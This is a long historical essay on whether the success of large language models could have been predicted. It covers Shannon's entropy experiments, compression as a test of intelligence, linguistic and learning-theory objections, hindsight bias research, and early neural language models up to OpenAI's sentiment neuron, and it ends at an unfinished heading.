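# Was the success of large language models predictable? A history of pretraining and preference tuning

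## The training recipe, and what it would mean to have predicted it

A large language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The recipe for making one has two main parts. Developers first train a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. They then tune it on human examples and human judgements of its answers. The finished model can translate, summarize, write software and hold a conversation, although nobody writes separate code for these abilities.

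The recipe developed in steps between the late 1940s and the 2020s. Whether anyone could have known it would work depends on the step and on what counts as knowing in advance.

### Pretraining

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, given "so long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to anything else. To produce text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the network again on the longer passage. A chatbot generates its whole answer by repeating these steps.

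Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was, and that number is the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gave the true next word a probability of 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is −log₂(0.25) = 2 bits, as much surprise as learning how two fair coins fell. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 1 bit, at 0.01 it is about 6.6 bits, and a model that was certain and right would score 0. Over a longer text one takes the average: if the model gave four successive true tokens 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the losses are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, and the average is 1.75. (Many papers use natural logarithms, so that a probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39 "nats". Only the unit differs.)

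After each batch of text, the training program slightly changes the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the text at this stage, called pretraining, because it already contains the right answer at every step. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Jason Wei uses sample sentences to explain how learning to predict words can teach a network other things. To rank "Copenhagen" above "London" after "The capital of Denmark is", a network needs some geography. To rank "15" above "11" after "3 + 8 + 4 =", it needs some arithmetic. This is a good argument that knowledge would lower the loss, but it doesn't show that training would find that knowledge, since grammar and stock phrases already lower the loss a good deal. Wei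 calls it an open question why these models work so well.

Two network designs recur in this history. An LSTM ("long short-term memory") reads text one step at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it can use a name from five hundred words back only if the summary still contains it. A transformer, which researchers designed for machine translation in 2017, processes each token using information taken directly from the other tokens available at that position.

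### Tuning

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Jurafsky and Martin cite two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are plausible continuations of text on a web page.

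Instruction tuning is the first remedy. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good answers and continue training the model on them. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

Preference tuning comes next. Its target is a ranking of candidate answers, whereas fine-tuning on examples uses a curated answer (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the simplest arrangement, the model writes two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better one. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. The preferred answer need not be good. Jurafsky and Martin show a pair about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie in which the chosen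 answer is false, and they remark that such data still seem to help if the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

Current practice has more stages than this. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, describes three phases of training before any tuning starts, then fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. Jurafsky and Martin likewise end their outline with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) calls such pipelines "increasingly elaborate". Someone who expected great things of pretraining in 2015 therefore can't claim, on that basis alone, to have predicted the whole recipe.

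### Senses of "predictable" and "accident"

In one sense, a result is predictable if someone could derive it from theory, as astronomers use the laws of motion to calculate the minute of an eclipse decades ahead. Predicting a language model's abilities this way would require an argument, made without running the experiment, that a network trained to predict tokens must acquire some particular ability.

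Extrapolating from a measured trend doesn't require understanding its cause. A parent who marks a child's height on the door frame every birthday can guess next year's mark without knowing anything about growth hormones. Such guesses can be very accurate, but they fail when the child stops growing. The relevant trends here are scaling laws, fitted formulas for how the loss falls as models, data or computing power grow. Wei points out that the loss falls smoothly with size, while performance on a given task may stay near chance and then jump. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model would be able to do arithmetic.

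A cook who opens a café beside the site of a future railway station is making an informed bet. The cook has no theory of cafés and no trend for that street, but has reasons to think the café could succeed and has invested savings in it. Such a bet can be sensible even when it is much more likely to fail than succeed. A laboratory's large investment in a model therefore does not show that the laboratory knew the model would work. Its leaders may have thought failure more likely but the possible reward worth the risk.

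Finally, a discovery can be predictable in the sense that someone was bound to make it once the inputs were cheap, whether or not anyone foresaw it. For example, once most people carried a phone with a camera and an internet connection, somebody was going to build a popular service for sharing photographs. This kind of predictability can leave the date uncertain by years.

"Accident" is also ambiguous. It can mean a by-product of work with another aim, as when a builder digging a foundation finds a hoard of Roman coins. It can also mean a surprising success, as when a hobbyist with a metal detector hopes for a coin or two and finds the same hoard. The transformer's success in language modelling was an accident in the first sense, because its designers were working on translation. Whether a result surprised the people who were aiming for it is a separate question, and their papers sometimes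 contain evidence about it. An accident of either kind can also be something that another team was bound to find a year later.

### What counts as evidence

Good evidence of foresight is a dated statement, made before the result and specific enough to be proved wrong. "A model ten times larger will score above 60% on this test" could be proved wrong, unlike "Computers will one day understand language." Spending is also dated, and it is harder to fake than words, but budgets seldom record what the spenders expected to get for the money. Among thousands of guesses about AI, a few will come true, so even a specific forecast should be judged alongside the same person's other forecasts and what other informed people were writing at the time. If someone gave an event a 20% chance and it happened, we can't tell from that one case whether 20% was a bad estimate.

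Memoirs and interviews do not meet this standard, and experiments have examined why. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied how knowing an event's outcome affects people's judgement. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that presented one outcome as true. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four endings were false.

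Among the English-speaking students, those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory was likewise 21.3% among students who weren't told the outcome and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

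The ending also changed which facts looked important. According to the passage, the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point relevance scale, Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Anyone who now searches old papers for early signs of ChatGPT is in much the same position as these students.

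One could fairly object that learning an outcome should sometimes raise one's estimate of how likely it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) accepts this and gives the example of an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If two of the first four draws are blue and the fifth is blue too, one has learned something about the mix. But this kind of learning doesn't explain the results of Fischhoff's second experiment, which asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the announced outcomes 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, which is roughly a historian's task, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

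People also misremember forecasts they actually made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible events, such as a meeting with Mao. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, the distortion was weak.

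The size of hindsight bias is unsettled. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The size of the 1975 effect is therefore not reliable. However, the Brazilian study used historical vignettes with neutral outcomes and did not test people's memory of their own forecasts, which is the concern when a researcher recalls in 2023 having always believed in scale. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many real-world settings.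 It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. That is a reason to read what people wrote at the time instead of just trying to be fair.

### Who else was close

Documents can show what someone expected, but not whether others would have made the same discovery without them. The best evidence for that is other people making it independently. The sociologist Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science records thousands of such cases, which he called "multiples". For example, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Bell and Gray filed for the telephone at nearly the same time. Merton took multiples to suggest that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist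 and enough investigators are focused on the problem.

Two independent discoveries of the same result in one year are much better evidence that conditions were ripe than that the teams got lucky. Suppose ten teams work separately, and each has a 1% chance per year of stumbling on the result. The chance that two or more find it in the same year is about 0.4%. If conditions are ripe and each team has a 30% chance, the chance of two or more finding it rises to about 85%.

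Merton cautioned that the inference holds only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because the record contains the scientists who succeeded and usually omits those who worked on the same problem and failed. People who argue for inevitability tend to leave this out. Merton also proposed in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), but later counts give that hypothesis little support. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several and estimates a rate of roughly 2 to 3% of papers. In structural biology, where confidential deposits in a shared database show when two teams are working on the same protein, the figure is 2.9%. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67%.

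But the rate is not the same for all ideas. Clancy finds more duplication where scientists can see beforehand that a result will matter, and if the yearly chance for such a result is 10%, the chance of a twenty-year gap drops to 12%. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards could more easily go undiscovered for a long time. The case that language models were bound to be found therefore depends partly on whether people thought next-token prediction was important before it worked, and opinion was divided on that for a long time. AI researchers also read one another's papers within days and move between laboratories, so two similar models in one year count as independent discoveries only if the second team started before it could have heard of the first.

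The same questions apply to every episode, from Claude Shannon's games of around 1950, in which people guessed a text letter by letter, to the reasoning models of the mid-2020s. What were the researchers aiming at? What did they expect, and did they write it down before they knew the results? What did they find? Who else was close to the same findings by a different route?

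## What theory implied before neural language models

Engineers who send text down a wire can save time by giving short codes to common letters, as Morse code gives E a single dot. How much time they can save depends on how predictable the text is. To work out the savings, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, treated English as the output of a random process that picks each letter with probabilities that depend on the letters before it. He set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

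### Shannon's experiments

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) printed a series of imitations of English, each using more of the language's statistics than the last. When he gave every letter the same probability, the result began "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When he chose each letter based on the two before it, he got near-words such as "pondenome" and "demonstures". When he chose each word based on the one before it, he got a passage containing "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

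He made the later samples by hand, with ordinary books. To find a letter that might follow T, he opened a book at random, read until he came to a T, and copied the next letter. Then he opened the book at another page and searched for the letter he had just copied. He would have liked to see longer-range versions, but he wrote that "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

Shannon concluded that "a sufficiently complex stochastic process will give a satisfactory representation" of a source such as English. He made this claim to justify an assumption he needed for his theorems about codes, and he never suggested that such a process could answer questions, as ChatGPT does.

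Shannon still lacked a good estimate of how predictable English is, because published tables of letter groups stopped at three letters. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he used people's guesses instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics. A subject guessed each character (a letter or a space) of an unfamiliar passage, trying until right before moving on to the next. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times.

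For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random samples of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, so he could measure how well a subject guessed the next letter when zero to fourteen preceding letters were known. He ran a similar test with 100 letters known. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary.

The number of guesses does not directly give the entropy, which is the average loss of the best possible predictor. Shannon proved that it lies between two bounds. If qᵢ is the share of characters that an ideal guesser finds on guess i, and F is the entropy in bits per character, then

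$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. If the guesser was 80% sure of the first guess every time, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the guesser was certain of 60% of the characters and considered two candidates equally likely for the rest, it is 0.4 bits. Both cases produce the same record of guesses, and their entropies are exactly the two bounds.

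With no letters known, Shannon's bounds for English were 3.19 and 4.03 bits. They fell to 1.2 and 2.1 with fourteen letters known, and to 0.6 and 1.3 with 100. These figures are rough. The upper bound rose from 1.7 to 2.1 between thirteen and fourteen known letters, although extra context cannot make an ideal guesser worse. Shannon also proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, and argued from "rough calculations" that it held for people too. Later work changed the range little. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, argued for 1.1 bits or less.

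People who could see the previous 100 letters predicted the next one much better than Shannon's tables of three-letter groups, which gave about 3.1 bits per character. They were therefore using a great deal of structure that the tables missed. A machine that found the same structure could predict text far better than any method of the time. Shannon's 1951 paper did not discuss how a machine might find it.

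### The value of longer context

A conjecture made in 1990 by the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg implies that the uncertainty keeps falling after 100 letters. Hilberg replotted Shannon's estimates with logarithmic scales on both axes. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), he saw a dozen points on a "straightish line" and conjectured that the total entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length. The uncertainty about the next letter would then halve each time the context quadruples. If it is 1 bit after 100 letters, it should be 0.1 bits after 10,000, and it should approach zero as the context grows. In the limit, a reader would know every letter in advance. Dębowski considers this unrealistic but doesn't rule it out.

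The evidence was too thin to settle the matter. Dębowski's *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* describes other researchers who fitted curves that drop quickly to a fixed floor, and a group around the physicist Werner Ebeling who combined Hilberg's square root with a floor of about 0.4 bits per letter. These curves look much alike below 100 letters but imply very different things about long texts. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) calls Hilberg's evidence "meager" and prefers a weaker version of the hypothesis that allows a floor. In that version, the part of the entropy above the floor grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent nearer 0.8 than 0.5.

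Language models eventually made a direct test possible. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured four models' loss on real text at each context length. On web pages, the loss fell within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and was still falling at about 10,000, with no plateau, as Hilberg had predicted. But the decline was much slower than the short contexts would suggest, and in poetry the loss seemed to level off. A model's loss is only an upper limit on the entropy of the text, and Scheibner and colleagues could not tell how far the differences between genres came from the models' training data.

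Anyone who took Hilberg's conjecture seriously in 1990 had a reason to want predictors with long memories. It is about English, though, and doesn't specify how much text or how large a network a learner needs. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made that connection decades later in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, which used a form of the conjecture to derive the exponents of scaling laws.

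### Prediction as understanding

Shannon noticed that prediction can compress a text. If someone guesses a text letter by letter and replaces each correctly guessed letter with a dash, an identical twin can restore the original from the result by making the same guesses. Modern compression programs do this with probabilities. If a model assigns a text the probability P, arithmetic coding can store the text in about −log₂P bits, which is the model's total loss on that text, so a model that predicts better also compresses better, and vice versa.

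Ray Solomonoff used this connection in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964) to define an ideal predictor. Imagine every possible computer program that could have produced the data so far. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, and predict by a weighted vote. Suppose that the true source of the data is a probability rule μ, which some program of K bits can compute. That program's weight alone guarantees that the ideal predictor's probability for any data x is at least 2⁻ᴷμ(x), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

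$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K+\text{constant}$$

where M is the ideal predictor. However long the data, the ideal predictor pays only about K bits in total for not having known the rule at the start. This is a remarkable guarantee, since it covers grammar, physics and anything else a computer can simulate. Unfortunately no computer can run the predictor, because there is no general way to find out which programs ever produce the data.

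Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, applied the idea to conversation in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). He compared compression with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?" Given the probability P of every string that people might write, a machine can calculate the probability of an answer a to a question q as P(qa)/P(q). If it drew its answers from that distribution, it would respond just as people do. Mahoney concluded that perfect compression is at least as hard as the imitation game.

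He also tested seven compression programs on two novels. The best needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, well above the 1.3 that he took as the upper limit for people. He then altered one of the novels by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases. If a program uses grammar, swapping words should make its compressed file larger. The swaps generally worsened compression more for the better programs. This is early evidence, though from only seven programs, that lower loss goes together with more use of linguistic structure.

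In August 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started a contest based on the argument. KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006) reported that he offered 50,000 euros for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia below the record of 18 megabytes, to encourage "intelligent compressors". The prize money and the amount of data later grew tenfold.

Supporters knew of some gaps in the argument. The 2009 version of Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* calls it "an open question" whether a program can learn a language model solely from unlabelled text. Mahoney thought the answer was probably yes, since a blind person can learn from other people's words that the sky is blue. He wrote that it was "not known" whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

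A larger difficulty is that the argument applies only to a perfect predictor, and an excellent one may still lack an important ability. Suppose a corpus contains one addition problem per million characters, and a model that cannot add needs 7 extra bits to encode each answer. Learning to add would lower its average loss by 0.000007 bits per character, which a researcher would hardly notice. The argument also gives no reason to expect that a network good at continuing web pages will be useful for other tasks.

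The argument also leaves open how much computation a good approximation requires. Mahoney's *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (2000) describes an earlier neural compressor that needed days of training on a file of 10 to 20 kilobytes and then ran 1,000 times slower than standard methods. Mahoney's own network handled a similar amount of text in about two seconds, but it was a small two-layer network that predicted one bit at a time.

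In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, written around 2000, Mahoney plotted size against loss for more than 30 published models and extended the trend to the range Shannon had estimated for people. He concluded that a solution would need about 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10¹³ characters, which is thousands of times more than his upper figure. This doesn't refute his estimate, because a better learner might need much less text, but the estimate was far too low as a guide to the method that worked. Mahoney also argued against using more than a gigabyte of text in the benchmark, because he thought that with a much larger collection a program could simply count sentences and would have less need to learn rules.

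According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record of September 2024 compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 110.8 million, including the decompressor. That is 0.89 bits per character, which is well within Shannon's range, yet the program can't hold a conversation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because about a quarter of the file consists of tables, links and other markup, and no one has measured how well people predict it. Still, the compression rate that looked like the threshold for human-level AI in 1999 has turned out to be a poor marker of it.

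The contest's rules also steered entrants away from the method that succeeded elsewhere. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, limits entries to one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory, and excludes graphics chips on the grounds that they "stifle creative/innovative ideas". The program's size also counts, so a contestant can't submit billions of trained weights. An entrant could submit a short program that trains a network from scratch as it reads the file. Huge transformers have achieved the best compression this way, but they are too slow for the time limit. In a 2007 mailing list reply to Mahoney, Ben G accepted compression as a test of advanced AI but compared improving existing compressors to trying to reach the moon by improving pogo sticks. He thought it would take "a different sort of architecture".

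### Reasons to expect failure

Many linguists thought statistics of this kind were the wrong way to study language. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical, although presumably neither had ever occurred in English. Chomsky concluded that a statistical model would rule both out on the same grounds.

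The conclusion follows only if a model must treat all unseen sentences alike. Fernando Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), built a model that doesn't. It assigns words to 16 hidden classes, which it learns from newspaper text, and predicts a word in two steps:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{current})=\sum_{c=1}^{16}P(c\mid\text{current})\,P(\text{next}\mid c)$$

Pereira's model could give a reasonable probability to a pair of words that never occurred together in its training text, if similar pairs did. It made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which refuted Chomsky's claim that a statistical model would rule out both sentences on the same grounds. Probability still differs from grammaticality, because a common mistake can be more probable than a correct but strange sentence.

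Another of Chomsky's arguments held up better. English lets a speaker put one "if … then" inside another, in principle without limit. A process with a fixed number of internal states, such as those that produced Shannon's imitations, can't keep track of all the open pairs. Chomsky was right about such models, and Pereira's has the same weakness because it looks back only one word. But this objection is about the memory of a particular kind of predictor, and doesn't settle what one with a much longer memory could learn.

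A theorem by E. Mark Gold seemed to raise a more basic obstacle. *Language identification in the limit* (1967) treats a language as a set of strings. A learner sees an endless sequence that contains every string of the language at least once and no others, and it guesses a grammar after each string. To succeed on a class of languages, the learner must eventually guess a correct grammar and never change it afterwards, for every language in the class and every such sequence. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The class of regular languages and the class of context-free languages, both standard in linguistics and computer science, meet this condition, so neither can be learned in this sense.

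A hostile teacher can show why. Suppose the infinite language is all strings of the letter a. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses that the language contains only "a", which a learner that can identify every finite language must eventually do. The teacher then adds "aa", repeats the two strings until the learner guesses that these are all, adds "aaa", and so on. The full sequence is a legitimate presentation of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

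Real text isn't chosen to mislead the learner. If examples are drawn at random from a source with stable probabilities, the absence of a string becomes evidence, so a learner that has seen a million sentences without "aaaa" can reasonably suspect that the string is not in the language. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from positive examples alone. Such results depend on some knowledge of the probabilities. Dana Angluin proved in 1988 that if the source may have any distribution, random examples make no more classes learnable than Gold's worst-case sequences do.

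Gold's theorem is correct, but it was never evidence that next-token prediction would fail, in part because its standard of success is much stricter than a language model needs. A model that gives a total probability of one in a million to sentences outside the language has failed to identify the language, but its loss is barely affected. Gold himself suggested that children might still learn a language because they receive some information about what is ungrammatical or start with a restricted set of possible languages.

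Statistical learning theory gave a different reason for doubt. A model with enough adjustable numbers, or weights, can overfit, meaning that it memorizes its training examples and then does badly on new ones. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), Eric Baum and David Haussler studied networks of simple on–off units that sort inputs into two classes. They found that, for a network with W weights and a tolerated error rate of ε, a guarantee requires on the order of W/ε examples, times a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, an error rate of 10% requires about ten examples per weight. Many people took results like this as advice to keep networks small, although a guarantee that a certain number of examples is enough does not imply that fewer will fail.

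Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues exposed the problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the correct labels on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories with random ones. A standard image network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned every training label, but its accuracy on new images was about 10%, which is chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same network reached about 86% on new images, even without the usual measures against overfitting. Both cases used the same network, number of photographs and training method, so no bound that depends only on those things can explain why only one generalized.

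The experiment showed that the old bounds could not justify ruling out large networks. It didn't explain why large networks generalize, or show that they would do so on text. Pretraining also differs from the classical setting, because a network that sees most of its text only once has little chance to memorize it. Llama 3.1 405B had about 37 training tokens for each parameter, so even by the old rule of thumb it was not too large for its data.

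### What more text could do

While theorists argued about limits, a few researchers measured what happened when they used more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft studied how to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". Edited text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label them, and the same is true of next-token prediction. Earlier work on the problem had mostly used a million words or fewer, while Banko and Brill trained four fairly simple learning methods on up to a billion.

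All four methods kept improving up to the largest amount of text tested. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of words, so each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly similar gain. The differences between methods were small compared with the gains from more text, and Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between designing algorithms and collecting data. A forecaster could have extended this trend sixteen years before the first large studies of scaling in neural networks. However, the trend covered only one narrow task, and it couldn't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

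Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google went much further in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). They trained models on up to two trillion tokens, which neural language models would not match for well over a decade. Their models predicted each word from the four before it by counting word sequences in the corpus. If a five-word sequence occurred in the corpus, the program used its relative frequency. If not, it dropped the earliest word, looked up the shorter sequence and multiplied the result by 0.4. They called this "Stupid Backoff". It was worse than the best conventional method on small corpora and nearly as good on large ones, and it needed so little computation that 1,500 machines could process 1.8 trillion tokens of web text in about a day.

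The models helped a translation system choose fluent English for Arabic sentences. Brants and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. As they increased the smallest corpus from 13 million to 237 million tokens, the score rose from 35.6 to 38.3 with the best conventional method, or about 0.6 points per doubling. On the general web text, each doubling added only about 0.15 points. The smaller gain may be partly because the test consisted of news, while most web text does not.

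More text could not fix the method's short context. Four English words, with their spaces, are about 22 characters, while Shannon's subject could look back at 100.

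## From word prediction to GPT-1, 2003 to 2018

Counting word sequences uses only a short context, and it also treats words as unrelated symbols, so a program that has often seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" learns nothing from it about "A dog was running in a room". Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues at the University of Montreal used these sentences in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003) to explain how a neural network could do better. Their network represented each word by a few dozen numbers, now called an embedding, and computed the probability of each possible next word from the embeddings of the last few words. Training adjusted the embeddings along with the rest of the network. Words that appear in similar contexts ended up with similar embeddings, so what the network learned about "cat" also applied to "dog".

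Bengio and colleagues trained such networks on the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English, and on about 14 million words of news. Combined with a simple counting model, the network beat the best pure counting model by about 0.3 bits per word on the Brown corpus and 0.1 on the news. They presented this as progress in language modelling itself, which mattered because speech recognizers and translation systems used language models to choose between candidate sentences.

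In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008), Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston used word prediction to help train a network to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. Labelled examples were scarce, so they also trained the network on other tasks. For one of these, they took short stretches of Wikipedia, replaced the middle word of some with a random word, and trained the network to tell the real stretches from the altered ones. This helped more than any other extra task. They concluded that one network could learn several language tasks together, and that unlabelled text could improve its performance on a task that used labelled examples.

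### Pretraining a whole network

By 2015 an LSTM could in principle read a whole document, but training one on long documents often failed. To make training more stable, Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, first trained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier. They tried two ways of doing the first step: training the LSTM to predict the next word, and training it as a "sequence autoencoder", which read a whole text and then had to reproduce it from the LSTM's final internal state.

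One of their tests was to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative. An LSTM that started from random weights got 13.5% wrong. Pretraining with the autoencoder cut the error rate to 7.24%, a little better than the previous record of 7.42%. Pretraining with next-word prediction did slightly worse, at 7.64% in their table, although their text gives 8.98%. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction did worse because it is "a short-term objective", which teaches the network only what it needs for the next few words.

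Dai and Le had an early success with pretraining and argued against next-word prediction, the objective that later became standard, but their own results were mixed. Next-word prediction did slightly better than the autoencoder at sorting newsgroup posts by topic, with an error rate of 15.3% against 15.6%. On small photographs, predicting the next row of pixels gave an error rate of 18.0%, against 25.1% for the autoencoder.

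They also found that more unlabelled text helped. On a set of short film reviews, adding 7.9 million Amazon reviews to the autoencoder's pretraining cut the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. They called it "very significant" that cheap unlabelled text could make up for a lack of labels. But the Amazon reviews closely resembled the test reviews, and they didn't try pretraining a single model on general text. A follow-up by Le and two other colleagues, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), started the two halves of a translation system from language models, one for each language.

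### OpenAI and the sentiment unit

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, put most of its early effort into projects other than language models, including robots and agents that played video games. In December 2016 it released Universe, software that let a program operate games, websites and other applications by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that an agent with experience of many such environments would quickly master new ones. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, later admitted that nothing was working during this period.

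Alec Radford, who joined OpenAI in 2016, wanted to find out whether language models were useful for anything. He later said that most people saw them as toys that occasionally produced a sensible sentence. He first trained one on two billion Reddit comments, and it was of little use. He then turned to a narrower collection, Amazon product reviews, because OpenAI had limited computing power.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gave a more scientific reason for the choice of training text. Earlier researchers had trained general sentence models on novels and tested them on product reviews, with disappointing results. Radford and colleagues suspected that the models were too small and the novels too different from the reviews. They therefore chose 82 million product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, "to have a similar distribution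 as our task of interest".

They trained a variant of the LSTM to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character. Its running summary of the text was a list of 4,096 numbers, called units. Training took one pass through the data and about a month on four graphics chips. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, within the range Shannon had estimated for people, although product reviews are probably easier to predict than a biography of Jefferson.

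Radford and colleagues tested what the network had learned by running it over sentences from film reviews and training a simple linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers it produced at the end of each. The classifier correctly judged 91.8% of sentences as positive or negative, compared with the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 232 labelled sentences were enough to match the old record, which had taken 6,920.

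The classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units, and one of them carried almost all the information about sentiment. On the IMDB reviews, a simple cut-off on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high value, the network generated favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a low value, it generated mostly complaints.

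These results were impressive but narrow. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, the classifier reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a method based on counting short word sequences. It hardly improved when given the full set of labelled examples instead of about ten, which suggested that the network had stored little else of use. The network also did badly at judging how similar two image captions were in meaning.

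OpenAI's researchers were looking for useful representations as "a side effect of language modeling", and they had picked text in which sentiment matters a great deal for predicting the next word, so a good sentiment classifier was the by-product they were hoping for. But they wrote at the time that they were "very surprised" by the single unit.

The post's five authors, among them the research director Ilya Sutskever, also believed the effect to be "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict what comes next. They suggested training on a wider range of text and on video, and thought that larger models might do better still. Because the post dates from April 2017, more than a year before GPT-1, it is good evidence of what the experiment led Sutskever to believe. But the prediction was about learning useful representations, and the post doesn't say that such a model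 could answer questions or follow instructions.

### ULMFiT and ELMo

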